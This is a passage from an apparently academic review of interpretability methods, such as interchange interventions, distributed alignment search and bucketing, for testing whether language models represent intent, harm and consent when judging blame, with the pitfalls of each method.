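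Dasdan and colleagues looked for effects of wording in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by recording which neurons were most active on 54 moral prompts. Automatically generated descriptions linked about 5% of these neurons to ethics. On trolley problems, where someone can sacrifice one person to save five, the most active ethics neuron typically ranked third, compared with ninth on other dilemmas and role-playing prompts. The descriptions of some highly active neurons also mentioned details of the setting, such as the lever that diverts the trolley. The researchers didn't change any activations, so they can't show whether the lever neurons or the ethics neurons affected the verdict. Neither the number of neurons in a group nor how active they are is enough to establish their effect.

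### Directions that can replace one another

Internal directions can be distinct and still have the same effect. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined six moral systems in 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system had its own direction in a small subspace related to moral endorsement, but the researchers could substitute one direction for another when they intervened. How well this worked depended on which system they were targeting.

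*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) suggests a reason. Directions for Kantian ethics (centred on duties), utilitarian ethics (centred on consequences), virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement shared a large component. This component resembled a general instruction to apply some ethical framework, and in every layer it was at least six times as large as the component that distinguished the frameworks.

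Other work finds more separation between kinds of moral concern. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode them as distinct directions, and that changing these directions predictably changes moral behaviour. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) found that probes for duty-based ethics partly worked on stories about virtue, while probes for everyday morality failed badly on stories about justice. The probes also depended partly on the surface form of the test questions, so some of the separation may come from the question templates.

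Moral systems and kinds of concern differ from facts about a case, since a model could recognise that a story concerns autonomy without representing whether Tom agreed. The findings on substitution would still matter for facts. If directions for harm and lack of consent both make a verdict harsher, both may work through a shared component. Removing that component, as Yu and colleagues do when they steer intention, helps only if the researcher has compared the direction with the right alternatives, which should include general badness.

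### Which swap would decide?

None of these results show how the network reaches its general evaluation. It might first represent intent, harm and consent separately, combine them, and pass the result to a stage that it also uses to evaluate manners and camping trips. Or words and phrases might raise and lower the evaluation directly, with nothing in the network representing consent.

A shared stage fits both explanations, since every verdict has to end in an answer like "good", "wrong" or "yes". General evaluation is usually enough to judge Liga and colleagues' short phrases. "Mocking a crying child" is worse than "comforting a crying child" in almost any context, so a network could judge the pair from the verb. The twins are slightly better evidence for separate factors, because "your child's" and "your own" don't have fixed moral values. But the word "child" might still make the evaluation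 harsher, even if the network doesn't represent who would get hurt.

The deciding test needs stories in which a factor and the general evaluation conflict, and stories about consent to the use of a car can provide this. In each row of the table, the researcher uses directions learned on other stories to copy the part of the hidden state that supposedly encodes consent from the source into the base.

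| Base story | Source story | If the copied part carries consent | If it carries general evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara borrows Tom's car to go shopping, with his permission | Mara takes Tom's car without asking, to get a bleeding stranger to hospital | "not to blame" becomes "to blame" | stays "not to blame" |
| Mara takes Tom's car without asking, to go shopping | Tom lends Mara his car, knowing that she will use it to rob a shop | "to blame" becomes "not to blame" | stays "to blame" |

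In the first row, the source is an admirable act done without consent. Copying the lack of consent can make Mara's shopping trip look worse, which copying the act's general evaluation can't do. In the second row, the source is a crime that Tom agreed to help with. Its consent, rather than its badness, should excuse Mara's use of the car. A warm or hostile tone would push the verdict the same way as the general evaluation, so these swaps also rule out tone as an explanation for success. Other sources would be needed to separate consent from words such as "permission".

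A similar test for harm could use a base story in which Mara angrily throws a plate at Tom and misses. In the source story, she breaks one of his ribs while restarting his heart. Copying the injury should increase blame, while copying the favourable evaluation of the rescue should reduce it. If the model resembles Cushman's participants, copying the injury should barely change how wrong it judges the throw to be. The test would need a graded measure, because the model probably already blames Mara in the base story.

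If the consent swap works, a second experiment could test whether consent acts through the shared stage. The researcher would copy consent at the words of the story, before the information reaches the last token, while holding the ten heads from Liga and colleagues' study at their values from the unmodified base run. If the swap then has less effect, part of consent's influence passes through heads that also matter for verdicts on rudeness and bad luck. Some effect should remain, because replacing these heads' output removed only about a fifth of the difference between moral verdicts.

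## When does a successful swap fail to show how the model judges?

Suppose copying consent from the robbery story makes the model excuse Mara for taking the car without asking, and the result holds on new stories. A researcher could still draw the wrong conclusion. The swap might change the verdict by a route the network doesn't normally use, the search might be flexible enough to succeed on any network, or the score might average over stories that the model judges in quite different ways. Researchers found these problems in tasks such as completing names and recalling facts, not in moral vignettes, so applying them to blame takes some extrapolation.

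### A route the network does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a swap can have exactly the predicted effect without touching the representation that the network uses. Their example is a network with three hidden units. To put it in terms of blame, let the input be how deliberate an act was, from 1 for an accident to 5 for a stabbing. The first and third units copy the input, the second is always 0, and the output is

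blame = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third.

Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is the same for every input, so copying either one from the stabbing into the accident leaves the output unchanged. But distributed alignment search (DAS) can copy along any direction, including one that mixes the first two units equally.

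| Copied from the stabbing into the accident | Units after the swap | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Equal mixture of first and second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the two stories differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second. Copying along the mixed direction splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each unit. This raises the second unit above 0 for the first time, and its weight of 2 turns the change into 4 extra points of blame. The DAS loss depends only on the output, so it doesn't favor the third unit over this direction. As in every interchange intervention, the copied value occurs on a real input, but no real input produces the combination 3, 2, 1.

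Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. Each layer of a language model has an MLP, a block that processes every token separately. In this model, the MLP expands its input to 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded state have no effect on anything later. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". They searched inside one MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the hidden state after the same layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

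| Copied | Inside the MLP block | Hidden state after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the hidden state, all three swaps work. Inside the MLP block, most of the effect depends on dimensions that have no effect by themselves, and copying the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. The researchers tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so good transfer doesn't rule out this problem. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

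Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They take the third unit of the small network, which both sides consider the right direction, and remove the part that cannot affect the output. Copying along the remainder raises blame only from 1 to 1.8, so 80% of the effect is lost and the right direction also looks illusory. By the same calculation, the mixed direction loses only 60%. These figures depend on not rescaling the shortened direction to length 1. With rescaling, which Makelov and colleagues use in their experiments, both directions keep their full effect. Either way, the check does not single out the mixed direction in this network, partly because the output is a single number. The objection is therefore weaker against the results from GPT-2.

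Wu and colleagues also point out that the swap inside the MLP block changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They had found interchange intervention accuracies (IIA) of around 85% in Alpaca, and they regard 4% as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure log-odds, because several components often contribute to one answer, and three components with effects of this size would together reliably change it.

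The deeper disagreement is about what counts as the true explanation. In any network, activations vary along directions that later layers ignore, and Wu and colleagues don't find a swap suspicious for including some of them. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP block might contain two signals about the names that normally cancel out, and that the swap would then change only one of them. They consider this unlikely because the same kind of direction exists in a block with random weights.

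A researcher studying blame can work without settling this dispute. They can search for intent in the hidden state between layers, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, because everything computed earlier at that token has to pass through it. They can also copy the whole state from one story into another that differs only in intent. If this barely changes the verdict, but copying only a few directions within the state does change it, those directions probably don't play the role they have in the theory.

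### Maps that can match anything

DAS only rotates the hidden state before swapping part of it, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom, every causal model is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
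- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the causal model's variables in the right order.
- The network already gives the right answers to the task that the causal model solves.

A complicated enough map can work roughly like a lookup table. Each hidden state identifies the story that produced it, so the map can match each pair of base and source to a hidden state that makes the network give the answer the causal model predicts for that swap. In ordinary stories, where violent verbs and intent go together, the intent model and the hostile-word model both fit the network's verdicts. An unrestricted map could give each an IIA of 100%.

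The theorem doesn't cover a rule that the network's ordinary verdicts contradict, such as blaming Mara whenever Tom's shirt is red. But in experiments, flexible maps succeeded even with networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing names, using a causal model with one variable for the order of the names. A non-linear map reached 100% IIA in models with random weights. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout the model's training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

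Conclusions about where a network represents something can also depend on the type of map used. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the layer no longer represented the separate comparisons. The drop disappeared with a non-linear map.

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can learn the map from limited examples or that it will work on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its IIA was low. Transfer tests can therefore help detect overly flexible maps, though they did not expose the problem in GPT-2's MLP block.

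*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem to an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition of running a program, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even a contrived map gives a researcher real control over the network, and they are willing to call this implementation in a minimal sense. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in untested cases, and a map that is foreign to how the network works is unlikely to do that.

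This is their main reason for restricting the maps. Linear maps are a plausible choice because later parts of a network can easily use information that is stored linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols that way. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only if there is reason to expect linear storage, and they admit they can't formally justify their own inclination to expect it.

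In studies of blame, restricting the search to linear maps makes a successful swap more informative but a failed one less so, because the model might store intent nonlinearly. A researcher who tries more complex maps should report how interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new kinds of story changes with the maps' complexity, and should test the same maps on a network with random weights.

### Scores that look only at answers

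Because IIA depends only on answers, Muratore and Mathis can leave out most of the causal model. They use what they call a semantic program, in which the researcher lists the answers a variable can produce and gives a rule for which answer should follow a swap. For a multiple-choice question, the program consists of the four option labels and the rule that the base takes on the source's position. It doesn't describe how a network finds the right option.

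With the same data and training budget, this method performs about as well as DAS, which needs a full causal model and hand-picked pairs of prompts. In one test, pairing 383 prompts at random and using the network's own answers as targets gave an IIA of 90.8%, compared with 91.4% for hand-picked pairs with the correct answers as targets.

A program for blame could list "yes" and "no" and use a simple rule. If the base story contains harm without consent, the verdict after the swap should match the source's answer to "Did Mara mean to?". Otherwise, the verdict should stay the same. The method does as well without a theory of the inner steps as DAS does with one, so a high IIA is little evidence for those steps. Evidence for them has to come from swaps at each step, like the separate swaps Prakash and colleagues made for a drink's position and its name.

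Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that a subspace where swaps succeed may not be the only one and might act through an unrelated pathway. In one test, they trained a subspace on questions with lettered options, then changed the base questions' labels to digits. The model answered 95% of the digit questions correctly, but swaps moved its answer to the source's position in fewer than half of the pairs. The model apparently had another way to find the answer, outside that subspace, when the options had digits.

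### Averages that hide where a theory holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that a theory is slightly wrong about every story, or that it is right about most stories and badly wrong about the rest. The method that Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose can tell these apart. It develops the older idea of looking for the largest group of examples within which every swap works:

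1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Link two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted answer in both directions, then look for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

The researchers tried it on a version of GPT-2 trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C". DAS found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of 78%. The inputs split into one bucket where "A and B" was false, so the final answer matched C, and another where "A and B" was true, so the final answer was always "true". The location apparently held C rather than the final answer. If A, B and C are each true half of the time, a location that holds exactly C would score 81%, close to the 78% they found.

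The conjunction model of blame has a similar structure, since Mara is to blame only if she acted with intent and there was harm without consent. Suppose a researcher finds a location that seems to hold the verdict but holds only Mara's intent. Swaps there would work among stories with harm and no consent, because the verdict in those stories depends only on intent. Swaps between these stories and the rest would often fail. The buckets would then show that the causal model is missing a variable for harm without consent.

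Swaps would also work among the remaining stories, but only because every verdict there is "no". The same problem affects one published result. In Llama-3.1-8B, directions for the language of a city had an IIA of only 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so its success is little evidence that the directions can transfer a language. A bucket of blame stories needs to contain pairs in which the swap should change the verdict.

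Buckets can also show that a theory holds only for some kinds of story. Suppose 70% of the vignettes concern injuries and 30% concern gossip, and swapping intent works for every informative pair of injury stories but fails whenever a pair includes a gossip story. If the informative pairs have the same mix of stories, the swap succeeds in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of them. That looks like a failed search, although the theory is right about 70% of the stories.

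Li and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. They gave it lists of ten sentences like "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled what. They tested the theory that the model looks up the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were linked under this theory, which held for the first three sentences and the last one but failed for those in the middle. If models track people in long vignettes in a similar way, a swap of Mara's intent might fail just because she appears halfway through the story.

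A researcher could make almost any theory look right by discarding the stories that don't fit it, so the classifier in the last step is essential. In the Gemma experiment, the classifier could predict from the model's internal features which new inputs belonged together, and swaps among the inputs it selected had an IIA of 98%. Blame has no agreed right answers, so in the first step the researcher would have to keep the stories on which the network's ordinary verdict matches the theory, and should report how many stories this leaves out.

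Li and colleagues note that their method requires a starting hypothesis, and that they mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. Large buckets may be harder to find for a hypothesis that combines intent, harm and consent.

### From an average effect to a single verdict

"The model blamed Mara because it took her to have acted deliberately" is a claim about one verdict. Swap experiments usually measure an average over many. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability research often runs such claims together. They distinguish three levels, using a model that refuses harmful requests as their example:

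- Association: certain activations predict whether the model will refuse.
- Intervention: changing those activations changes how often it refuses across a set of prompts.
- Counterfactual: for one particular prompt that got past the model's refusals, a given change would have made it refuse.

The average effect of a swap across stories doesn't establish its effect in each story, because an average can hide opposite effects. If copying intent raises the log-odds of blame by 3 in half of the stories and lowers them by 1 in the other half, the average effect is +1, but the effect isn't +1 in any story.

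A researcher can rerun a neural network on the same accident with a different hidden state, which shows how that one swap affects that one verdict. It doesn't show how the model would have judged the accident if it had taken the act to be deliberate, because that condition doesn't specify a hidden state. Intent copied from the splinter story might change the verdict while intent copied from a rugby tackle doesn't. The researcher also has to decide what else may change. If the model infers negligence from the harm, for example, that inference could stay as it was or adjust to the new intent. The researcher needs a causal model that settles these choices before "would have judged" has a definite meaning.

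Joshi and colleagues also warn against confusing a sufficient cause with a necessary one. If copying intent into the accident makes the model blame Mara, then the copied part can produce blame, but the model may not need it to blame her for the stabbing. To test whether it does, the researcher can copy the lack of intent from an accident into the stabbing. If the verdict stays "yes", something else, such as the violent verb, may be enough to support it. Even then, the model may normally rely on intent, because some components only become active when others stop working.

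In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this more to loose vocabulary than to unreliable findings. Verbs like "encodes" and phrases like "the circuit" suggest that a component is unique or necessary when the experiment showed only that changing it has an effect. A careful report on blame would state which stories were used, the direction of the swap and the size of the effect before saying that the model "uses" intent.

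### When the model reasons in writing

The swaps described so far mostly affect a verdict that the model gives right after the prompt. Many language models now write out their reasoning first, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found, using Reddit posts, that this can change the verdict.

Suppose the model writes "Mara tripped, so she didn't mean to cut him" before it answers. Every later token can then draw on these words. A researcher who swaps intent at the answer token changes one hidden state but leaves the sentence in place, and attention in the remaining layers can bring the original information back. The reasoning may also end with "so she is not to blame", in which case the model only has to repeat that verdict. A failed swap at the answer token would then be weak evidence that the model doesn't use intent, and a successful one might only have replaced the final answer.

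In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, swaps at the end of the reasoning rarely produced the intended action. These swaps left earlier parts of the reasoning in place, which may be one reason so many failed.

An experiment on blame could separate the influence that passes through the written text from the influence that bypasses it. This table gives invented log-odds for an accident, starting at −3.

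| Change to the model's run | Written reasoning | Log-odds of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Copy intent at the words of the story | Kept exactly as it was | −2.5 |
| Copy intent at the words of the story | Written again after the swap | 2 |
| No swap | One sentence edited to state that Mara meant to do it | 1.5 |

In this example, the swap has little effect when the old reasoning is kept, but a large effect when the model writes new reasoning. The edited sentence has nearly the same effect without any swap. Intent would therefore affect the verdict mostly through what the model writes. If the change in the first row had been large, the model would be using information about intent from the story, whatever its reasoning said.

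A model can write different reasoning each time it runs, so the second row needs many runs with the swap and many without. Editing a sentence changes the text, which brings back the problem of cue words. The researcher should compare the edit with others that use similar words but leave Mara's intent unchanged, and should remove any verdict that appears later in the reasoning. The model may also correct the edited sentence because it contradicts the story, so the researcher should let the model continue writing after the edit.
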